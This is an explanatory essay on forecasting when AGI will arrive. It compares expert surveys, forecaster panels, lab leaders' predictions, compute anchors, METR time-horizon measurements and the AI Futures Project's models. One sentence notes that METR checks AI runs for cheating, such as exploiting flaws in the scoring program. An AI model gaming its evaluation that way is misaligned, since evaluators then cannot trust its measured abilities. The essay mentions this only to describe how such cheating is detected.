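1. They fit a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers. The curve gives that person's chance of HLMI by every future year.
2. For each year, they take the average of everyone's chances. If three people give 90%, 40% and 5% for 2050, the combined chance by 2050 is 45%.
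3. They read off the year in which the combined chance reaches 50%.

The first step loses some information, because a gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers and usually can't pass through three points. Adamczewski found that one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, while the curve fitted to their answers gave 99.98%. But when he used more flexible curves that matched every answer exactly, the combined result hardly changed.

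The averaging matters more. Suppose four people give an event a 1% chance by 2060 and a fifth gives it 90%. The average is almost 19%, although the median is 1%. Adamczewski found this pattern in the answers about full automation of labor. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority gave very low chances and a minority gave high ones. For 2080 and 2100, the answers clustered near zero and near certainty. A single date for such a group would match the views of few of its members.

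Averaging the years instead would be worse, because a few people typed in enormous numbers that pushed the mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation to about 784,000 years. Adamczewski prefers the median, which avoids this problem, though he has very low confidence that it is an improvement. The median can differ noticeably from the result of averaging the curves. In the 2016 survey, the median answer for full automation in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) was 100 years, but the averaged curve reached 50% only after 120.

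Published graphs of the results also show a narrow band around the combined curve. This band shows how precisely the survey measured the average, but readers can easily mistake it for agreement among respondents. When Adamczewski pooled the answers about tasks and occupations, a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance of automation by 2048, and another quarter gave more than a 60% chance.

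### Why were two similar events 69 years apart?

The dates from 2023 were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labor. The HLMI date was 13 years earlier than the one from 2022, and the full automation date was 48 years earlier, but the two were still 69 years apart.

The definitions don't justify the gap. Jobs are made up of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job. Full automation should even come slightly sooner, because its definition requires only that the machines "could be built." Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what explains the gap, but the published results make some explanations much less likely than others.

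The gap was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. Random variation would not produce a large gap in the same direction four times.

The gap appears in the raw answers, before any curve fitting or averaging. The median respondent put a 50% chance of HLMI at 20 years and of full automation at 70 years.

**The assumption about science.** Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so the later date for full automation could include the risk of a war or some other catastrophe. That risk would have to be very high. When Adamczewski reran the original method, HLMI had a 50% chance by 2047, while full automation had only a 20% chance by 2051. If disruption were the only difference, it would have to prevent automation by 2051 in at least 60% of the cases where it would otherwise have happened:

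1 − (0.20 ÷ 0.50) = 0.60

It is hard to believe that AI researchers think such a catastrophe is more likely than not within three decades, so the assumption probably explains at most a small part of the gap.

Before respondents date full automation, they estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and they think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has considered "every task" in the abstract. This is the most plausible explanation, though it is untested. AI Impacts could test it by asking half of the HLMI group to think of the hardest task first.

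"Task" may suggest a self-contained exercise like those in AI benchmarks, while "occupation" suggests responsibility, colleagues and the law, so respondents may have considered obstacles to adoption despite instructions to ignore them.

If the preceding questions caused the gap between the two dates, it is unclear which date to trust. Thinking about hard cases can correct a careless answer, but it can also lead respondents to overestimate an obstacle. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how far their own areas of AI had progressed towards human level since they started working in them. At the same rate, those areas would reach human level in a median of 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. This favours the earlier date, but only weakly, because reaching human level in one area is easier than reaching it in all of them.

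Adamczewski regards the two questions as different framings of the same one, and pools the answers with equal weight. His combined forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. But 2073 lies between two inconsistent answers and doesn't correspond to either question. He also looked at 20 works that cited the survey. Seven gave at least one of the two dates, and six of those gave only the earlier one, for HLMI. It is better to quote 2116 alongside 2047.

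### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio, the 50% date for HLMI was now 2042 and the date for full automation was 2098.

| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The predicted wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024. Eight years of that drop are the time that passed between the surveys, and the other 19 are a change of opinion. Most of that change came between 2022 and 2023, around the launch of ChatGPT. The shift between those two years was too large to be a framing effect, because even the framing that gave later dates in 2023 gave a shorter wait than both framings combined in 2022.

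Grace and colleagues found that respondents in 2023 gave later dates than those in 2016 for 15 of the 18 specific tasks included in both surveys, but their date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 14 years earlier. This suggests that respondents based the HLMI date more on a general impression of progress than on a calculation from one milestone to the next.

The latest answers were about 21 months old when they came out. The respondents had not seen GPT-5 or the systems of 2026, so 2042 reflects their opinion at the end of 2024. Nobody has asked the same people again, but the previous trend suggests they would give an earlier date now.

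Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Of the researchers, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five, so the median answer was around 2029 to 2031.

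That is more than a decade earlier than 2042, but the definition is much easier to meet, because a system can have a wide range of abilities without doing every task. The poll also included only 103 people, so even with a perfectly random sample, a result near 50% could be wrong by about ten percentage points. The poll is weak evidence for any particular year, but good evidence that a fair number of published researchers in late 2026 were willing to say AGI had arrived.

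### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same people. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel consists of AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists. The institute also puts the same questions to superforecasters, who have very good records at predicting geopolitical events, and to members of the public.

Changes of opinion are easier to interpret when the same people are asked again. In the AI Impacts surveys, the date can change because the respondents are different. The institute, by contrast, can compare each person's answers over time. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale. The average rating among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rating rose by about twice as much.

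The institute asked about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- **Performance:** In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The comparison is with how well professionals performed in 2025.
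- **Cost:** Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

A footnote on the same page instead describes the event as the first year a commercial system beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This would be a stricter standard in each occupation, since the world's best lawyer is far better than one at the 90th percentile. The footnote also leaves out the cost limit. Accounts of the forecast may differ depending on which description the writer read. The longer description is more precise, and the institute uses it when reporting the results.

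The event that the panel forecast depends on the panelists' agreement as well as on the longer definition. The institute asked for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI existed, and for the year in which this would happen. This avoids Metaculus's problem with obsolete tests, because the panelists can judge whatever systems exist at the time. But they may be slow to agree, and the answer depends on who is on the panel by then. A system that a company keeps for its own use would not count, however capable it was.

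The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

### Removing the condition

Since the experts' dates assume agreement before 2100, multiplying each chance by 0.80 gives the chances without that assumption.

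| Year | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 | Chance without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional median is the year in which the middle column reaches 62.5%. If the probability is spread evenly between 2050 and 2065, that year is 2057 or 2058, so the condition makes the headline date seven or eight years earlier.

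Treating the panel's medians as one forecaster's views can go badly wrong, as it does for these three invented experts:

| | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Actual chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 95% | 70% | 67% |
| Expert B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Expert C | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| **Median** | **80%** | **50%** | **16%** |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the median expert here gives only a 16% chance by 2050. The shortcut works when experts who think AGI is more likely also expect it sooner. Those views seem to go together naturally, so 40% is a reasonable estimate. The institute could replace it with an exact figure by multiplying each expert's two numbers and then taking the median of the results.

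### What laboratory leaders say

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind moved his date several years earlier within ten months, according to Tom's Guide.

| Date of statement | Estimate | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
| May 2026 | Around 2030, possibly sooner | 2030 or a little earlier |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028 or 2029 |

"I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said in October. Part of the reason was progress in agents, which use tools to carry out tasks with many steps. In April he had said that AI systems still needed to learn continuously from experience, remember better and reason more consistently. His definition of AGI, a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain, seems to require all of these abilities, so his new date implies that researchers will achieve them within about three years.

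A careful forecaster's next revision should be about as likely to move the date later as earlier. If Hassabis expected to move his date earlier again, he should have done so already. His past revisions show that AI progressed faster in 2026 than he expected, but that doesn't mean it will do so again in 2027, so they aren't a reason to expect AGI sooner than he says.

His DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg has changed his mind less. In September 2026 he said he was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance of "minimal" AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Legg uses "minimal" AGI to mean a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, a lower bar than matching the best human minds. Executives at OpenAI and Nvidia had just said that AGI had been achieved, which he thought was premature. His forecast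 is easier to check than the others here because it has a definition, a date and a probability.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI". In a 2024 essay he described this as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to use a computer as a remote worker does and to work alone on a task for days or weeks. He wrote that it could arrive as early as 2026. He was more definite at Davos in January 2025. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports him saying that by 2026 or 2027 there would be systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things."

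The two statements describe different events. Powerful AI doesn't need a body, but "almost all things" would normally include plumbing and nursing. Amodei also went from saying it could happen to saying it would, without giving a percentage either time. The Davos forecast runs to the end of 2027, and people will probably disagree then about whether he meant physical work.

Leaders like these know things that survey respondents don't. They see models months before the public does, and they know how much computing power their companies will have for the next ones. That knowledge is most useful for predicting the next year or two. Hassabis can't tell from an unreleased model's performance when somebody will work out how to make models learn continuously. His date and Legg's also aren't independent evidence, because both men work at the same company and see many of the same results.

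They also have reasons to prefer early dates. The prospect of AGI attracts investors and recruits and gets governments' attention. Hassabis has acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. An early date can also support the case for regulation, or for slower releases of the most capable models, which Amodei has called for.

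Even if every leader were sincere, there would be a selection effect. People who think AGI is many decades away are less likely to found a company to build it, so the heads of these companies would tend to expect it sooner than other well-informed people.

### Choosing a source

Definitions probably don't explain most of these differences, because HLMI is harder to achieve than the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI but has an earlier date. HLMI covers physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people, while the institute allows them to cost five times as much. The date for HLMI is 2042, and the institute's is 2050, or about 2057 without the condition. The institute's experts had also seen 16 more months of progress when they answered.

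Some of the reversal may come from the institute's requirement that the panel agree, or from how each organisation combined its answers. But the two groups may simply hold different views. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. A forecaster therefore can't convert one group's date into another's by adding a few years for a stricter definition.

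The AI Impacts surveys are most useful for showing how researchers' opinions have changed, because the main questions have stayed nearly the same since 2016. Their individual dates are less reliable because the wording of the questions affects them so much. The institute's panel is better for a date tied to a precise definition, and its results include the chance that the event won't happen this century. An employer who wants to know when AI could do office work at a reasonable price could start from the panel's estimates of a 20% chance by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050.

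Company leaders' near-term forecasts deserve more attention than their incentives might suggest. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that experts and superforecasters had mostly underestimated progress, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. He suggests that when leaders said something would happen in six months, a better estimate was six to 18 months.

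Nobody knows whether that rule works for longer forecasts. If it did, Hassabis's forecast of two to three years would become two to nine years, or roughly 2028 to 2035. That range includes both his latest estimate and the one he gave in December 2025.

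## Estimating a date by extrapolating trends

Forecasters can extrapolate a trend instead of collecting opinions. They measure a quantity that changes steadily, estimate its growth rate, and calculate when it will reach a chosen threshold. The threshold is the hardest of these to choose because there is no AGI to measure.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used the human brain to set the threshold. Her draft report estimated when somebody could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She worked in four steps:

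1. She started from an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ calculations per second.
2. She used the brain to make several guesses, called anchors, at how much calculation training would need. In a billion seconds of life (about 32 years), a brain does 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ calculations, which is the basis of the lowest anchor. The highest, about 10⁴¹, represents all the brain activity in our evolutionary history. Most of the others describe a neural network of roughly brain size, with different assumptions about how long each training task lasts.
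3. She weighted the anchors by plausibility, which gave a probability for each amount of calculation.
4. She projected how much calculation a developer could buy each year as chips became cheaper and budgets grew, and lowered the amount needed as algorithms improved. The chance of transformative AI by a given year was the chance that the training was affordable by then.

Ajeya Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had decided that an AI able to automate AI research would be enough to qualify.

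The weights matter a great deal because the lifetime and evolution figures differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, or about 56 doublings. Even if affordable computing power doubled every year, the two figures would give dates about 56 years apart. Nobody could check which anchor was right, though prices and budgets are easy to check. Sarma and colleagues report that the central estimates from models that project computing power in this way are now in the 2030s. They want outsiders to test the assumptions behind these models as thoroughly as climate models are tested.

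Cotra now works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do rather than how much computing power went into them.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced its measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. The paper gave OpenAI's o3 model a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

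METR first pays contractors to do the tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average. They get the same instructions as the AI, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI system six times on each task and checks suspicious runs for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring program.

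Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the time the task takes a human:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, and k is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. METR uses the same curve to find the 80% horizon, which is the task length at which the chance of success is 80%.

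The two horizons can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Those two points imply a shallow curve, with a k of about 0.58. That curve gives the model a 22% chance of completing a 40-hour task, although METR had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more at the time.

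An AI system with a 50% horizon of two hours may always succeed at some two-hour tasks and always fail at others. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's first set of tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and AI systems are usually several times faster at the tasks they complete.

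METR's contractors start out knowing nothing about the project, as a new employee would, so METR thinks the completion times it records for them are probably longer than an experienced insider would need. A system with a 16-hour horizon may therefore not be able to do work that would take two days for someone who has maintained the same program for years.

### Measurements in 2026

The first four rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which recalculated earlier results with a larger set of tasks. METR corrected a mistake in its fitting in March 2026, so these rows aren't strictly comparable with the later ones.

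| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

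The intervals become very wide near the bottom because METR was running out of difficult tasks. The journalist Timothy B. Lee explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR needs some tasks that a model can do and others that it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks available, so METR had little evidence for setting an upper bound on the estimate. METR's David Rein stressed on Twitter that the measurement was "extremely noisy."

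When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It had already increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had timed people on only five of the 31. The other 26 durations are estimates. If those estimates are twice as long as they should be, horizons in that range could also be about twice too long.

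METR published new evidence on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that needed judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

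### Choosing a doubling time

In METR's January figures, horizons doubled every 196 days measured from 2019, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* shows how much the choice of doubling time matters. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, while doubling every three and a half months multiplies it by about 10.

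A recent period is more relevant if progress has permanently sped up, but it contains fewer models, so a single unusual one can change the estimated rate. The choice of tasks also affects the rate. With METR's older tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days rather than 89. METR attributes the change in trend to new tasks that were probably drawn from a slightly different range of difficulty.

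Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is also much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of human time.

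This could make the progress of 2023 and 2024 look faster than it was, because models were crossing the easy stretch. A forecaster can avoid the problem by using only models above that stretch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes, and nine months later Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes, which is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. Two models with wide intervals are too few to establish a trend, but the easy stretch doesn't seem to explain the fast recent rate.

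Cotra's forecast shows the danger of relying on the older trend. In January 2026 she estimated that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and she added some time in case progress had sped up. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the next month. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she wrote that her software forecasts already felt "much too conservative". She then predicted more than 100 hours by the end of 2026, according to the news site AI Productivity, but warned that at such lengths "the whole concept of time horizon starts to break down."

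### From 16 hours to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours. Sarma and colleagues suggest that policymakers should reconsider long timelines once AI can complete software projects that take several weeks, so a month is a useful target. The number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of the target divided by the current horizon:

log₂(167 ÷ 16) = 3.4 doublings

Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes 7.0 doublings from the same starting point. The table gives the time to each target from the release of Mythos Preview in April 2026.

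| Doubling time | To a working month | To a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months (February 2027) | 20 months (December 2027) |
| Four months | 13.5 months (May 2027) | 28 months (August 2028) |
| 196 days | 22 months (early 2028) | 45 months (January 2030) |

Using a different doubling time moves the date for a month-long horizon by about a year and the date for a year-long horizon by about two years. These dates are for a 50% success rate on the kinds of tasks METR uses.

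Uncertainty about the starting point also widens the range of dates. With a doubling time of four months, the trend reaches a working month in 17 months if it starts from 8.5 hours, but in only six if it starts from 55 hours. A single measurement of one model is therefore consistent with any date from October 2026 to September 2027. An error in the starting point shifts the date by the same amount however long the forecast is, whereas an error in the doubling time shifts it more in longer forecasts.

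Requiring a higher success rate makes the predicted date later. For Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon was almost 11 times the 80% horizon. If the ratio is the same for Mythos Preview, its 80% horizon is about an hour and a half. That horizon would have to double 6.8 times to reach a working month. At four months per doubling, this would happen in July 2028, 14 months later than if 50% success were enough. An employer might need a much higher rate, but METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks and the result would be sensitive to a few broken ones.

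### The automated coder

The AI Futures Project uses METR's measurements in a larger model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster, are two of its members. They co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027.

AI Futures Project's first milestone is the automated coder, which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which a company developing AGI would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company that reached this point might still employ engineers, because engineers and AI together could do more than AI alone.

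The model starts with effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. It relates effective compute to the time horizon and calculates when the horizon will reach the level needed for an automated coder. It also includes a feedback loop. As AI takes over more coding and research, algorithms improve faster, so effective compute grows faster and the next milestone comes sooner.

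In the three months to April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5.

Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, that change alone moves the predicted date about six months earlier. The change is a judgment about what a software engineer's work requires, and measurements of time horizons cannot confirm it.

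One reason to set the requirement low is that many long projects can be divided up. AI Productivity reports Cotra's point that a month-long software project is often dozens of smaller tasks that AI systems could do in parallel. METR tries to exclude such projects from its measure, so it counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks. If much of a software engineer's work can be divided, a company could reach the automated coder before AI has a year-long horizon. But if the remaining work is mostly deciding what to build and keeping a large system consistent, even a year-long horizon might not be enough.

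### Doublings that get faster

If an 80% horizon of an hour and a half doubled every four months, it would take 10.4 doublings, or until about September 2029, to reach a working year. Kokotajlo expected an automated coder more than a year earlier, mainly because the model allows doublings to get faster.

Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. The time for n doublings is then:

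4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months

For 10.4 doublings, this gives about 27 months instead of 42, which puts the date in mid-2028. But the formula never gives more than 40 months, however large n is, so a horizon that follows this curve becomes infinite in the summer of 2029.

The model behind *AI 2027* used a curve of this kind. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long criticism of the model. He argued that *AI 2027* gave little justification for the curve's shape, that the curve fitted past horizons badly, and that a graph the *AI 2027* team had shared publicly didn't match it. He also showed that the starting horizon had surprisingly little influence on the date.

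A simple calculation reproduces the last point. Suppose today's 80% horizon were a thousand times shorter, about five seconds. With a constant doubling time of four months, reaching a horizon of one working year would take 40 months longer. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, it would take only nine months longer. Such a forecast depends mostly on the assumed acceleration and very little on the measurements.

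In his reply to titotal, Lifland agreed to correct several errors but defended the accelerating curve. He argued that each further doubling should require fewer new skills. Someone who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one, whereas going from a one-minute task to a two-minute task might require something new. An AI that was better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so the curve has to bend upwards at some point before then.

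That argument is plausible, but it doesn't show when the bend begins or how sharp it is. In METR's data from 2019 to March 2025, an exponential with a constant doubling time fitted much better than a hyperbolic curve, which also becomes infinite at a finite date. Doublings have since become faster, which favours Lifland's view, although a single permanent speed-up would look similar over such a short period.

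The model titotal criticised gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the automated coder. Lifland's own median was 2030 because he expected the model to contain unknown mistakes. In Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, he writes that 2030 now looks more accurate.

### Extrapolating the speed-up instead

The August update acknowledges two weaknesses in forecasts based on time horizons. It is unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about how fast the doublings will accelerate. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead therefore added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.

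An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder:

log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) = 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months

That gives a date of about May 2028. The threshold is easier to interpret than a time horizon, but the starting value is harder to measure. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is between the 1.04 to 1.2 found in a METR experiment and the average of 4 in an Anthropic staff survey. If the true value was 1.04, which he considers roughly a lower bound, the same calculation gives 44 months, which moves the date to spring 2030.

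A third method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue to the level the forecasters would expect when an automated coder arrives. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. However, the same three people chose the starting values and thresholds for every method. They tried to choose them before looking at the results, but accept that they may have favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views. The methods would provide better evidence if people who disagreed about timelines had chosen the numbers separately.

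The update also clarifies that, from August, the project's dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Its members had previously been inconsistent about this, though some already made that assumption.

### The November revision

Less than three months later, the group moved its dates much closer. The main reason was a METR report on Anthropic, published on 5 November. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR estimated that AI assistance caused about 80% of the acceleration. On those figures, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast:

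1 + (0.80 × 0.9) = 1.72

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also arrive at a speed-up of 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive in the group.

The update focuses on a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, which is reached when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave this a 50% chance before 2029. All the forecasters now think it will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. An AI that can replace the best researchers could presumably do their programming too, so the new forecast implies an automated coder by then.

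Different ways of extrapolating gave medians from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest median came from running the existing model and keeping only the simulations in which AI was already speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. Those simulations were very unlikely under the model, so its predictions about what happens next in them deserve less trust than usual. The group lists possible reasons the model was wrong but hasn't settled on one.

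The 1.7 is uncertain, and METR said the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. At 1.3, with the same 80% share, AI assistance would account for a speed-up of only 1.24. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, on the grounds that it could help competitors, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment on the figure that moved the forecast most.

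METR also says its estimate might be too low for predicting the future, because automating more research tasks could speed up progress further. The November forecast depends heavily on that possibility. Moving a date earlier in response to the report is reasonable, but a move of more than a year based on one heavily redacted estimate may have to be reversed if later measurements are lower.

### Did Kokotajlo predict AGI in 2034?

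In October 2026, Voss (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AGI from 2027 to 2034, and dated the change to January 2026. But the article gives the early 2030s for autonomous coding and "around 2034" for superintelligence, a later and more demanding milestone than AGI.

A January article in Croatian based on the Guardian's reporting, tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*, agrees with the text rather than the headline and also gives 2034 as the new estimate for superintelligence. In its graphs, the AI Futures Project uses "AGI" for AI that matches top human experts, which it calls top-expert-dominating AI.

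The 2027 starting date that Voss gives is misleading too. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing it. Kokotajlo later wrote on X that by the time the scenario came out, its authors already expected things to take until after 2027.

By October the forecast was also out of date. In April, Kokotajlo had moved his date for the automated coder to mid-2028, and the August update had made the group's dates slightly earlier again. A month after the article appeared, the group gave a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028. Anyone quoting one of the group's forecasts should give its milestone and the month the forecast was made.

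The group also compares events with its scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimate that measurable progress was about 75% as fast as the scenario described.

### From software tasks to AGI

A month-long horizon on METR's tasks wouldn't by itself mean that AGI had arrived. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* made this point soon after the first results, when many readers took them to mean that AGI would arrive within five years. Forecasting AGI from performance on software tasks requires several further assumptions.

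The first assumption is that human time measures difficulty for AI. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus considers this a flawed premise for the whole graph. Fithian's analysis suggests that he is partly right, since human time predicts almost nothing about difficulty for tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes. Outside that range it predicts difficulty much better, at least for tasks of the kind METR uses. It is harder to know whether this holds for tasks that take several weeks, because so few people have been timed on them.

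The test tasks must also resemble real work. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists ways they differ from it that METR has acknowledged. A program can score every task, no task involves working with or against other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. METR found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and that their results were substantially worse when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

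These differences wouldn't matter much to a forecast if they made every model's horizon too long by the same factor. If horizons were always eight times too long, the date would be delayed by three doublings, or about a year at four months each. The delay would grow if AI improved more slowly at real work than on tests. Ramez Naam argues that this is happening in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that the length of research task OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Five months is a short period, but evidence of this kind could show that the extrapolation is wrong.

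Extrapolating to AGI also requires progress in other kinds of work to follow progress in software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use. METR reports similar exponential trends there but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

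Suppose a forecaster defines AGI as a system that completes five-day office projects in dozens of occupations with 80% success. Going from an 80% horizon of an hour and a half to one of 40 hours takes 4.7 doublings, which at four months each gives November 2027 for software. If the horizon in the slowest occupation is 100 times shorter and grows at the same rate, that occupation needs another 6.6 doublings, which moves the date to early 2030. If it also grows at half the rate, the date is late 2033. The AGI date therefore depends on the slowest occupation the definition covers, which METR's software tasks don't measure.

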